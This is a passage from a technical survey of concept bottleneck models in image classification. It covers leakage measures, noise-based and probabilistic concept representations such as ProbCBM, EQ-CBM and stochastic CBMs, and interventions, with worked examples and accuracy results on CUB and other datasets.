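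CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the model's value, c_i the true label and y the class. The entropy H(y) measures the uncertainty about the class before anything else is known. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. If species C and D are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The label for "yellow crown" is 1 for every bird, so it gives no information about the species, while the code of 0.6 and 0.7 settles it completely. The CTL score is therefore 1. After thresholding it is 0.

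By this standard, a model that exactly reproduces the labels of the random concepts has no leakage, because the labels themselves carry the information about parity. Mahinpei and colleagues object that a set of meaningless labels can reveal so much about the image, which is a different claim but largely compatible with this one.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the class that soft concepts add once the hard ones are known. A model that passes on only hard concepts therefore has zero leakage by definition. They use this definition to locate leakage with a decision tree. The tree first sorts the images by hard concepts alone, then grows further branches based on soft scores only where those scores can separate the classes better. The added branches show which images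 and concepts are affected.

A real disagreement remains about hard predictions that contain errors. Suppose that half the birds of each of two equally common species have grey legs, but a model marks grey legs as present on every bird of one species and on none of the other. Its CTL score is 1, the maximum, even though all its values are 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues reserve the term "hard" for models whose concept predictor learns without class labels, so nothing in training rewards such errors. Their measured scores for these models did not differ significantly from zero. This is good evidence about how the models behave, but the formula itself doesn't guarantee a score of zero.

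The CTL score also cannot detect a model that recognises the species of a CUB bird and outputs the attributes listed for that species. These outputs match the class-level labels exactly, so the score is zero.

### What the leakage scores reveal

Parisini and colleagues also define an *interconcept leakage* score (ICL), which measures whether the model's values for two concepts reveal more about each other than the true labels do:

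ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

For example, if leg colour and crown colour are unrelated among the birds but their scores rise and fall together, ICL is positive. To evaluate a whole model, the researchers average each measure over concepts or pairs of concepts.

They compared these scores with the damage that leakage does to interventions. To measure the damage, they replaced all of a model's concept values with the true ones and subtracted the resulting class accuracy from that of a class predictor trained on true concepts. In one comparison on images of simple 3D shapes, two models both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% class accuracy. Under full intervention, one lost no class accuracy, while the other, trained with a λ ten times smaller, lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL indicated this difference, although the ordinary accuracy figures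 did not.

Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this damage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 on CUB. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the model's values for the others. Its correlation with the damage was weaker in all eight settings, and was 0.44 on CUB. OIS was also clearly above zero for hard models and varied widely when the researchers recalculated it for the same model.

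CTL evaluates one concept at a time, so it can miss class information that appears only when several scores are combined. Intervention tests don't fully solve this problem, because good performance under intervention doesn't prove that leakage is absent.

The scores show what makes leakage worse. Leakage was higher when λ was small, but it never fell to zero, however large λ became. Models that passed on logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true relation between concepts and class was not linear, using a linear class predictor also increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the concept values then had to encode what the predictor couldn't compute.

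Parisini and colleagues found that in concept embedding models, stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the displayed probabilities but increased the amount of information about other concepts in the vectors that the class predictor uses. Someone who checked only the probabilities would think that leakage was decreasing.

### Minimal CBMs: noise of a fixed size

Another approach keeps continuous values but penalizes fine differences between them or makes those differences unreliable. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) note in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective requires the representation z_j to predict concept j but doesn't stop z_j from containing other information. In the extreme, z_j could encode the whole image.

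Their Minimal CBM adds random noise and a third term to the objective. For each image, training maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σ_j log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ_j KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)).

The first term rewards a correct class and the second rewards correct concepts. In the third, p(z_j | x) is a Gaussian whose mean depends on the image, and q(z_j | c_j) is a Gaussian whose mean depends only on the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the mean of q is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1, so the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their means.

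The penalty therefore pulls all birds with yellow crowns towards 3, whatever their species. The noise obscures the differences that remain. If species C had a mean of 2.5 and species D a mean of 3.5, the best guess of the species from one noisy value would be right only 69% of the time. Interventions also become simpler, because a person's answer corresponds to 3 or −3 and they don't require percentiles of the training logits.

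The noise has the same width for every image, so it doesn't show whether the crown is visible, and any doubt has to appear in the mean. If a concept has probability p of being present given the image, the third term alone is smallest when the mean is 3(2p − 1). For the half-hidden legs with p = 0.55, that is 0.3, close to the midpoint between "present" and "absent". The penalty therefore allows the mean to reflect doubt about the concept while discouraging other differences between images.

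Almudévar and colleagues tested the model by withholding some image properties from the concept list and measuring how much z reduced uncertainty about them, beyond the reduction from the concept labels alone. On MPI3D, a dataset where the task was to recognise an object's shape, one withheld property was the object's horizontal position. An ordinary CBM reduced uncertainty about this position by 28.1%. The figure fell to 10.7% with a weak penalty, 6.7% with a medium penalty and zero with a strong penalty.

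Class accuracy fell from 99.9% for the ordinary CBM to 92.7%, 46.0% and 24.9%. The last figure is close to the 24.2% accuracy of models that pass on only binary concepts. This suggests that the concepts alone support about that level of accuracy, and that leakage provided most of the ordinary model's accuracy.

The effect was much smaller on natural photographs. On CUB, the reduction in uncertainty fell from 3.8% to 2.4% under the strong penalty, with overlapping error margins, while class accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the reduction fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for images that vary a lot.

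Their results also show that measured leakage depends on where in the model one looks. On MPI3D, a model that passes binary concepts to its class predictor had as much information about horizontal position in its internal representation as an ordinary CBM (28.2% against 28.1%). The binary model's low class accuracy shows that little of this information reached the class predictor.

### Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models: noise that depends on the image

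Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, let the amount of noise vary. Two small output layers predict a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each concept, and the model draws the logit as

ℓ = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − βI(X; C).

X is the image, Z an internal representation, C the concept logits and Y the class. The first two terms reward concepts that are predictable from Z and informative about the class. The last term penalises information that the concepts carry about the image. Computing these quantities exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Galliamov and colleagues derive two approximations. One replaces the terms with entropies and prediction losses. The other estimates I(X; C) directly by comparing how likely a sampled logit is given its own image with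 how likely it is given other images.

Minimal CBMs penalise only information about the image that the concept label doesn't account for, whereas this penalty covers all information about the image, including whether the crown is yellow. The other terms therefore have to preserve the useful information. One of them rewards information about the class, whether or not it belongs to the concept. The code of 0.6 and 0.7 would increase both I(C; Y) and I(X; C), so the objective doesn't clearly rule it out.

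Adding the penalty improved class accuracy on CUB for every type of model tested. A soft, jointly trained CBM rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and ProbCBM rose from 71.8% to as much as 74.1%. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on AwA2, a dataset of animals, were mixed, and some models became slightly worse. On CUB, training for longer raised accuracy more than the penalty did. After 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, accuracy reached 79.5% without the penalty and at most 81.0% with it.

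The evidence on leakage is less convincing. The penalty lowered the OIS of the soft joint model on CUB from 4.69 to about 2.0, but OIS measures only information about other concepts, so we can't tell from it whether the scores contain less hidden information about the class. Parisini and colleagues also found OIS unreliable for measuring information about other concepts.

Galliamov and colleagues also report that plain CBMs retained less information about the image than penalised ones, even though the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that plain models discard useful information indiscriminately. Varying β from 0.10 to 0.90 changed accuracy very little, and they call that comparison inconclusive. The improvements may therefore come from something other than compression, such as the noise itself or the reward for class information.

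The objective doesn't train the predicted σ(x) to measure uncertainty about each concept in each photograph. Extra noise reduces I(X; C) wherever the other terms in the objective don't depend on a precise logit. A wide distribution for "yellow crown" could therefore mean that the crown is hard to see, or that its colour makes no difference to the predicted species.

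## A probability distribution for each concept

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProbCBM, which represents each concept in each photograph by a Gaussian distribution over vectors. A wide Gaussian is supposed to mean that the photograph leaves the concept in doubt, whereas the widths that Galliamov and colleagues' model predicts need not reflect such doubt.

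The idea comes from work on matching images. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh et al., 2018) replaced the single vector for an image with a probability distribution, called a probabilistic embedding. The distribution for a blurred or partly covered image could then spread over several regions of the vector space. In experiments on images of digits, the spread of an image's distribution correlated with how well the model performed on that image.

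### From a photograph to a probability

ProbCBM first passes the photograph of the bird on the twig through one image network that all concepts share. A small separate module for each concept then outputs a mean vector μ with 16 coordinates and a variance for each coordinate. For "grey legs", these define the distribution

p(z | x) = N(μ, diag(v)),

where z is a vector that stands for the state of the bird's legs and v lists the 16 variances. The covariance matrix is diagonal, so the coordinates vary independently of one another. Different concepts also vary independently, a restriction that *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removes in order to model correlated concepts.

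Each concept has two anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The model learns them during training and uses the same two for every image. The probability that the concept is present depends on which anchor z is closer to:

P(c = 1 | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)),

where a is a positive scale, also learned. ProbCBM draws 50 vectors from the Gaussian, computes this probability for each and averages the results.

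Averaging the probability over z can give a different result from computing it at the mean of z. Consider a one-dimensional example with the "present" anchor at +1, the "absent" anchor at −1, and a = 2. A point at z = 0.5 is 1.5 away from "absent" and 0.5 away from "present", so its probability is σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = 0.88. If z is instead equally likely to be 1.5 or −0.5, its mean is still 0.5, but the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, and their average is 0.55.

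To predict the species, ProbCBM joins the sampled vectors of all 112 concepts into one list of 1,792 numbers. A linear layer maps the list to a class vector h with 128 coordinates. Every species k has its own learned anchor g_k, and its probability is

P(y = k | h) = exp(−d‖h − g_k‖) / Σ_m exp(−d‖h − g_m‖),

with a learned scale d. The model averages this over the 50 draws as well.

Kim and colleagues train the two stages sequentially. While the class predictor is being trained, each sampled concept vector has a 50% chance of being swapped for the anchor that matches the training label, which limits how much the predictor learns from wrong concepts. The percentage made little difference to class accuracy except at 100%, when the class predictor never trains on predicted concepts.

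### What makes a Gaussian wide

The cross-entropy loss on the concept labels does little to preserve the spread of each distribution. If the legs are labelled grey and the mean lies at z⁺, spread moves samples away from z⁺ and lowers the average probability of that label. A network that can fit its training labels therefore gets the lowest loss with variances close to zero.

ProbCBM therefore adds a second term to the loss, the KL divergence between each predicted Gaussian and a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance v, this equals

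½(μ² + v − 1 − ln v).

The term is zero when μ = 0 and v = 1, and it grows without limit as v approaches zero, so the variances can't collapse. Its weight in the loss is only 0.00005.

The resulting width is a compromise between the cross-entropy and the KL term. When the network can predict the label, the cross-entropy keeps the variance low because extra spread would reduce accuracy. Extra spread matters little when the network can't predict the label. For example, if the best available probability for "grey legs" is 0.5, a mean halfway between the anchors gives exactly 0.5 at any width, so only the KL term influences the variances, and it pulls them towards 1. The Gaussians should therefore be widest for photographs whose labels are hard for the network to predict.

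Kim and colleagues measure uncertainty by the volume of the Gaussian, which they calculate as the geometric mean of the 16 variances. This requires no sampling. To measure uncertainty about the species, they pass the concept variances through the linear layer and take the determinant of the resulting covariance matrix.

The measure depends on having two anchors. With only a "present" anchor, the distribution for an image without the concept just has to be far from that anchor, so it can also be wide. Kim and colleagues report that such images then get much larger variances than images with the concept, which makes the volume an unreliable measure of uncertainty.

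### Accuracy with and without the distribution

Kim and colleagues compared class accuracy on CUB and on AwA2, the dataset of animals. They repeated each experiment three times.

| Model | CUB, 224 × 224 pixels | CUB, 299 × 299 pixels | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.670 | 0.708 | 0.877 |
| ProbCBM | 0.680 | 0.718 | 0.880 |
| ProbCBM with fixed vectors instead of Gaussians | 0.677 | – | 0.880 |
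| ProbCBM using only the means at test time | 0.679 | – | 0.880 |
| Concept embedding model | – | 0.759 | – |

The models all had nearly the same concept accuracy, about 95% on CUB at the lower resolution. ProbCBM classifies slightly more birds correctly than the ordinary CBM, but most of the gain remains when fixed vectors replace the Gaussians, so it seems to come from giving each concept 16 numbers instead of one. Using Gaussians instead of fixed vectors adds only 0.3 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 0.4 between runs.

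The concept embedding model is 4.1 points more accurate than ProbCBM. It is also larger, with 15.6 million parameters to ProbCBM's 12.5 million, and it trains both stages jointly. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to this joint training, which lets the vectors carry information beyond whether a concept is present. ProbCBM's vectors could also carry such information, because many different points have the same pair of distances to the anchors. Kim and colleagues list leakage as an unsolved problem.

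Replacing the 50 samples with the mean hardly changes the accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, the same replacement moved the probability from 0.55 to 0.88, so a large effect is possible in principle. But accuracy depends only on which species ranks first, so it would stay the same if that species' probability fell from 0.95 to 0.75. The spread may improve the probabilities without changing many decisions, but we can't tell from accuracy alone. *ReCBM* (2026) later used uncertainty more directly, to control which concepts may pass evidence on and which ones other concepts should help to correct.

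### Covered parts, changed colours and errors

Most of the evidence for ProbCBM concerns the width of the concept distributions. Kim and colleagues first used synthetic images of up to four handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. When they covered the upper half of a 7, uncertainty about the concept "7" rose sharply, and uncertainty about the image's class also rose.

On CUB, they covered the centre of each test image with a 64 × 64 patch, about 5% of the image at the higher resolution, and counted how often the uncertainty increased. It increased for more images with ProbCBM than with an ordinary CBM, a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout or a concept embedding model. This held for both concept and class uncertainty. ProbCBM's advantage shrank when its concept vectors had only four coordinates.

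Larger patches raised the average uncertainty further, as did larger shifts in hue, which distort the evidence for concepts such as wing colour. For the concept of buff-coloured legs, photographs of birds with no visible legs produced wide Gaussians between the "present" and "absent" anchors. The Gaussian for a bird with visibly buff legs lay near "present", and the one for a bird with red legs lay near "absent".

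Kim and colleagues also sorted the test images into ten equal-sized groups by uncertainty. Concept and class accuracy were lower in the more uncertain groups.

Finally, they tested interventions, in which a person corrects a concept in ProbCBM by replacing its sampled vectors with the anchor for the right answer. Correcting the 28 groups of CUB concepts one after another eventually raised class accuracy to 100%. Accuracy rose faster when they started with the groups containing the most uncertain concepts than when they chose groups at random.

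### Does the width show how visible a concept is?

*Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarises these findings as showing that concept uncertainty increases when relevant visual information is obscured. The tests support this for patches and hue shifts, but they are weaker evidence that a wide Gaussian for "grey legs" means the legs are hard to see.

The comparison after covering part of the image used the Gaussian's volume for ProbCBM but the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the other models. Entropy increases only if a probability moves towards 0.5. If the patch lowers the probability of "grey legs" from 0.55 to 0.30, the entropy falls from 0.99 to 0.88 bits, even though the image now contains less evidence. A volume that grew whenever a grey square appeared would get a perfect score on this test. To find out whether the Gaussians help, one would have to compare the volume with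 the entropy of ProbCBM's own probabilities, and check that covering the legs widens the Gaussian for "grey legs" more than the one for "yellow crown". The digit images illustrate such a difference between concepts, but the counts on CUB don't measure it.

The link between volume and errors has a similar gap. In any reasonable model, probabilities near 0.5 are wrong more often than probabilities near 0 or 1, and the loss favors wide Gaussians where the probability is near 0.5. The volume could therefore predict errors without adding any information beyond the probability. Ordering interventions by volume could likewise beat random order, which is an easy baseline, without the volume adding any information.

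*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* points out that ProbCBM's Gaussian describes a hidden variable between the image and the concept, not a distribution over the concept. A large volume therefore does not necessarily mean an uncertain prediction. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian might be centred on the "present" anchor at (1, 0), with the "absent" anchor at (−1, 0). If the variance is 4 along the line between the anchors and 0.01 across it, about three in ten samples land closer to "absent". With the variances swapped, practically every sample lands closer to "present", although the volume is 0.2 in both cases. The distance between anchors also differs from concept to concept, so the same volume can cover both anchors of one concept but only a small area around one anchor of another.

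The training labels further weaken the link between the width of a concept's Gaussian and its visibility. ProbCBM was trained on class-level CUB labels. If the rest of the photograph identifies the species, the network can predict the leg colour listed for it, and the loss favours a narrow Gaussian even when the legs are hidden. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested whether concept predictions depend on the relevant part of the image. It found that models with richer concept vectors, including ProbCBM, can reduce reliance on irrelevant parts in some situations but do not eliminate it.

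The opposite mismatch appears in Kim and colleagues' examples. In one AwA2 image, a deer has neither horns nor spots, but the labels for its class include both, and ProbCBM is highly uncertain about both concepts. One of the digit images contains neither a 0 nor a 1. A person would immediately see that it has no 1, yet the Gaussian for "1" is wide. In the training images, a 0 rules out a 1, and Kim and colleagues attribute the wide Gaussian to the absence of both digits. In both examples the image is clear, and the uncertainty is about which label such an image would have.

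Interventions reduce the width by definition, because an anchor is a single point and a corrected concept therefore has zero variance. The model's uncertainty about the species falls even when the correction is wrong, for example if the photographer enters the wrong leg colour. The determinant also reaches zero too early. The class vector has 128 coordinates and each concept contributes variation in at most 16 directions, so once only seven concepts remain uncorrected, the volume in class space is exactly zero, however uncertain those seven are.

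### EQ-CBM: an uncertainty computed from the score

*EQ-CBM* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) also predicts a Gaussian for each concept and compares it with a "present" and an "absent" vector. However, the uncertainty it reports doesn't come from the Gaussian's width.

For each concept, the model draws one vector from the Gaussian. A small network compares it with two stored vectors, q⁺ for "present" and q⁻ for "absent", and outputs two scores, e⁺ and e⁻. The concept activation is the softmax probability of "present", σ(e⁺ − e⁻). The stored vectors are running averages. For the concept "yellow crown", for example, each training image with a yellow crown changes q⁺ to 95% of the old q⁺ plus 5% of the vector drawn for that image. Images without a yellow crown update q⁻ in the same way.

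The model is *energy-based*, meaning it assigns each vector a number called an energy, which is low for plausible vectors and high for implausible ones. Training lowers the energy of vectors from real photographs and raises the energy of artificial vectors. The procedure creates each artificial vector by starting from random noise and taking 20 noisy steps towards lower energy.

After scoring the concepts, EQ-CBM selects either q⁺ or q⁻ for each one and passes only the selected vectors to the linear class predictor. If it selects "yellow crown" for a bird, the predictor receives the same vector for that concept whether the score was 0.55 or 0.99. This prevents the model from encoding the species in the score, such as 0.6 for species C and 0.7 for species D, but it also means that the class prediction doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the crown.

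The reported uncertainty is

u = 1 / (exp(LSE(e) − mean(e)) − 1),

where LSE(e) = ln(exp(e⁺) + exp(e⁻)) and mean(e) is the average of the two scores. With p as the concept activation, this simplifies to

u = 1 / (1/√(p(1 − p)) − 1).

The activation determines the uncertainty, so the uncertainty adds no information. An activation of 0.5 always has an uncertainty of 1, 0.88 always has 0.48, and 0.99 always has 0.11. The formula also discards differences in energy that could indicate that one vector is less like those from training. For example, scores of 5 and 3 give the same uncertainty as scores of 1 and −1, although their energies differ.

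Kim, Ahn and colleagues show a California gull whose belly colour the model gets wrong because of a shadow, and whose upper tail is out of sight. The model's uncertainty is high for both concepts. Given the formula, this means the activations were close to 0.5, which is useful to know but requires no separate measure.

EQ-CBM reached 79.3% class accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.0% for a concept embedding model and 76.3% for ProbCBM on the same image network. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it reached 56.6%, and the next best model reached 42.6%. ProbCBM did worse against a plain CBM with soft concepts than it had in its original evaluation. On AwA2, the plain CBM reached 95.1% and ProbCBM 92.5%. Removing the Gaussian sampling from EQ-CBM lowered its CUB accuracy only from 79.3% to 78.7%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

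In another experiment, titled "uncertainty robustness", EQ-CBM classified CUB birds placed on black or random backgrounds more accurately than the other models did. The experiment measured only class accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the reported uncertainty rises on unfamiliar backgrounds.

### Bernoulli indicators: needed or present?

ProbCBM needs concept labels and a network trained for the purpose. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) notes that ProbCBM's noise estimate can't be applied directly to concept activations from CLIP. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, by contrast, starts from CLIP and gives each concept a probability of being active.

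For concept j, the model draws an indicator

z_j ~ Bernoulli(σ(w_j · e)),

where e is CLIP's vector for the image and w_j is a list of learned weights. It multiplies the indicator by the CLIP similarity between the image and the concept's phrase, and a linear layer turns the products into class scores. An indicator of 0 thus removes a concept from the prediction, whatever its similarity.

The model applies this method twice. It first selects broad concepts, here the class names, for the whole image. It then splits the image into 16 patches and, for each patch, selects finer attributes, such as wing colour, from those that belong to the selected broad concepts.

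Training uses class labels and a preference for few active concepts, but no concept labels. The indicator for "yellow crown" is therefore trained to reflect whether using that concept helps classify the image. It could be off when a yellow crown is visible, because other concepts already identify the species, or on when the crown is hidden. For images of Sussex spaniels, the selected concepts include "devoted to its family", a trait that isn't visible in a photograph.

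The model also discards most of the information in each probability when it makes a prediction. It treats a concept as active if the indicator's probability is above 5%, so concepts at 6% and 99% are equally active, even though the model gives the first a 94% probability of being inactive.

The paper compares the indicators with CUB's 312 attributes using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes on both lists by the number on at least one. If the model marks 10 attributes, the annotators marked 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the index is 4/14, or 29%. The paper's index was 17.6% against the annotations of individual photographs and 32.5% against the species' attribute lists. Accuracy was about 80% in both comparisons, but a model that marks few attributes scores well on accuracy because most are absent from any given bird. The model may match the species lists better because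 it selects attributes typical of the class, though the annotations of individual photographs are also noisier.

### The Conceptual VAE: a word as a region

ProbCBM represents the concept "yellow crown" as a fixed pair of points and each photograph as a distribution. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the Conceptual VAE, which represents the concept as a distribution too. The model builds on a theory from cognitive science in which a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions correspond to qualities such as hue or size.

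"Yellow" could then be a region along a colour dimension, with a typical shade in the middle and less typical ones towards the edges. Tull and colleagues define the degree to which a colour z belongs to such a concept as

C(z) = exp(−(z − m)² / 2s²),

where m is the centre of the region and s its width. Suppose "yellow" is centred at 1 and "orange" at 0, both with a width of 0.5. A colour exactly in between, at 0.5, belongs to each to a degree of 0.61. The two degrees add up to more than 1 because they are not probabilities of competing answers. The crown may be in full view, and 0.61 then simply describes its colour.

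The model learns these regions with a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. The encoder outputs a Gaussian for the image, with one dimension each for colour, size, shape and position. Each word also has a Gaussian, with a learned mean and variance in the dimension it describes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the KL divergence from the image's Gaussian to those of its labels. The colour part of the Gaussian for a small blue square must therefore lie close to the region for "blue". The model names a colour by choosing the word with the smallest KL divergence.

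Tull and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 computer-generated images of single shapes on a black background. On a separate set of 300 images, it identified every colour and shape correctly, and size and position more than 98% of the time. When they added more colours, the regions were in rainbow order, although the labels contained no information about order. An earlier report, *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), extends the method to images with fewer labels, including just one.

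The width of a word's region represents the range of colours the word covers, while the width of the image's Gaussian represents how precisely the encoder has located the colour. If all words have equally wide regions, the width of the image's Gaussian changes every KL divergence by the same amount, so it does not affect which word the model chooses.

When concepts have regions of different widths, the uncertainty in an image can change which concept the model chooses. Suppose that "red" is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and "rufous" at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. From a sharp photograph, the model estimates the belly colour at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is 0.50 for "rufous" and 1.93 for "red", so the model chooses "rufous". A blurred photograph with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8 gives 3.46 for "rufous" and 0.17 for "red",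 so the model chooses the broader word, much as a careful birder would. The experiments with simple shapes don't test this behaviour, because nothing in those images is blurred or hidden.

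## A joint distribution over all concepts

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that a model should predict all its concepts jointly, so that correcting one can update the others. In its example, a model misjudges the main colour of a yellow warbler, and a birder corrects it to yellow. Yellow warblers are yellow all over, so the correction makes a yellow crown more likely too. An ordinary CBM doesn't update its estimate for "yellow crown", and neither does ProbCBM, because its Gaussians for different concepts are independent. The birder has to correct the crown, the breast and the belly one at a time.

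### Predicting concepts one after another

An earlier attempt, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), started from a different problem: independent predictions can't express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, it gives a probability of 0.25 to an animal having both.

Their model is *autoregressive*, which means that it predicts the concepts in a fixed order and lets each prediction depend on the earlier ones:

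P(c | x) = Π_k P(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}).

For each concept, a small network takes as input the image network's output and the zeros and ones already drawn for earlier concepts. To predict the species, the model draws 200 complete lists of concept values and averages the class probabilities over them.

Correcting a later concept also has to affect the earlier ones. To do this, the model holds the corrected concepts fixed, draws the others in order, and weights each resulting list of concept values by the probability it would have given to the corrected values. Suppose "yellow crown" comes first, with a probability of 0.5. The model gives "main colour yellow" a probability of 0.8 if it has drawn a yellow crown and 0.2 if it hasn't. When the birder confirms that the main colour is yellow, lists with a yellow crown get a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2, so the probability of a yellow crown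 rises to 0.8.

On CUB, Havasi and colleagues counted a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts were right. The autoregressive model predicted all 112 correctly for 81.4% of the photographs, compared with 68.0% for a model with independent hard concepts. Its class accuracy was also higher, at 81.7% compared with 79.5%.

The gain in concept accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because class-level labels allow at most 200 different concept lists. Predicting a whole list correctly is therefore nearly the same as identifying the species, and the autoregressive model's accuracies on the two tasks are almost equal. Much of what it learned about dependencies between concepts may be which lists occur.

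### A Gaussian over the logits

A stochastic CBM (SCBM) replaces the chain of small networks with one multivariate Gaussian over the logits:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), P(c_j = 1 | η_j) = σ(η_j).

The mean μ(x) holds one logit per concept. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ(x) holds the variances of these logits, and the other entries record which logits tend to be high or low together.

The network predicts a *Cholesky factor* L, a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, and computes the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ, because a matrix of arbitrary numbers might not be a valid covariance matrix. L also makes sampling easy, because μ + Lε is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ when ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian samples. For 112 concepts, L has 6,328 entries on or below the diagonal.

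The concept loss averages over M draws of the logits:

−log (1/M) Σ_m Π_j P(c_j | η_j^(m)).

The model learns dependencies between concepts from the product inside the average. Suppose a photograph doesn't reveal whether a bird's crown and breast are yellow, but in similar training images either both are always yellow or neither is. Two independent probabilities of 0.5 give the correct pair of labels a probability of 0.25. If the two logits instead vary together across draws and are far from zero, about half the draws make the correct pair nearly certain, and the average is close to 0.5. This higher probability lowers the loss, so training favours the covariance.

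The class predictor receives only zeros and ones, which is meant to prevent leakage. This makes joint training difficult because a small change in a logit usually leaves the drawn 0 or 1 unchanged, so the network gets no gradient to learn from. The *Gumbel-Softmax* method avoids this problem by adding random noise to the logit and drawing a 1 if the sum is above zero, then using a smooth value in place of the draw only when computing the gradient. If the logit is 0.2 and the noise is −0.5, the sum is −0.3 and the draw is 0. The smooth value could then be σ(−0.3/0.5) = 0.35, where the temperature, 0.5, controls the smoothing. In this "straight-through" version, the class predictor receives a hard concept while the concept predictor still learns from the class loss.

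A third term in the loss discourages spurious dependencies by penalising the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, the *precision matrix*. An off-diagonal entry of zero means that two logits are independent once all the others are known. "Yellow crown" and "yellow breast" could have a large covariance but a precision entry of zero if they are related only through the bird's main colour.

The covariance can be *amortised*, meaning the network predicts a new matrix for each image, or *global*, with one matrix for the whole dataset. A global matrix can be displayed as a single map of related concepts. Per-image matrices are more flexible, and the paper recommends them unless there is reason to think the dependencies are fixed.

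### A correction as conditioning

To apply a correction, the model fixes the logits of the corrected concepts and computes the distribution of the rest given those values. If S stands for the corrected concepts, R for the rest and η′_S for the inserted logits, the result is again a Gaussian:

mean: μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

covariance: Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR.

Take two concepts, "main colour yellow" and "yellow crown", whose logits both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8. The Cholesky factor writes them as

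η₁ = ε₁, η₂ = 0.8ε₁ + 0.6ε₂.

Setting η₁ to 2 fixes ε₁ at 2 and leaves ε₂ random. The second logit then has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, and the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The class predictor receives a value of 1 for the corrected concept.

However, the birder said only that the main colour was yellow, and under the model's assumptions a logit of 0.1 could easily have produced that label too. If the model conditioned on the label alone, the probability of a yellow crown would rise only to about 0.57. Inserting a logit of 2 is a much stronger claim than the birder made, so the size of the inserted value determines how far a correction spreads.

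### Choosing the inserted logit

The percentile rule of Koh and colleagues can backfire in an SCBM. The rule sets the logit of a present concept to the 95th percentile. If that percentile is 4 for "main colour yellow" and the model already gives the concept a logit of 5, a birder who confirms the colour lowers the logit by 1, and the estimate for a yellow crown falls with it. This can happen often, because if one bird in ten has a concept and the model ranks the photographs well, half of the birds with the concept have logits above the 95th percentile.

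SCBMs therefore look for the logits that make the person's answers most probable, subject to two restrictions. Each logit may move only in the direction of the answer, and all of them together must stay within a 99% confidence region around the prediction:

(η′_S − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S) ≤ χ²,

where χ² is 6.63 for one correction and 9.21 for two. With a single correction, the logit moves by 2.58 standard deviations. In the example it goes from 0 to 2.58, and the probability of a yellow crown reaches about 0.87.

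When the birder corrects several concepts, the region accounts for their covariance. If she says that the main colour and the crown are both yellow, both logits can rise to 2.88. If she says that the main colour is yellow but the crown isn't, the logits move only to 0.96 and −0.96, because this pair of answers is unlikely under the model. The remaining concepts then change correspondingly less.

### Accuracy, calibration and speed

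The SCBM experiments averaged results over ten training runs per model. CIFAR-10 had no human concept annotations, so the researchers used CLIP to label 143 concepts by checking whether each image was more similar to a concept's phrase or to its negation.

| Model | CUB class accuracy | CUB concept ECE | CIFAR-10 class accuracy | CIFAR-10 concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.72% | 2.44% | 69.73% | 4.93% |
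| Concept embedding model | 69.60% | 3.25% | 72.24% | 7.11% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 69.24% | 2.73% | 68.88% | 6.07% |
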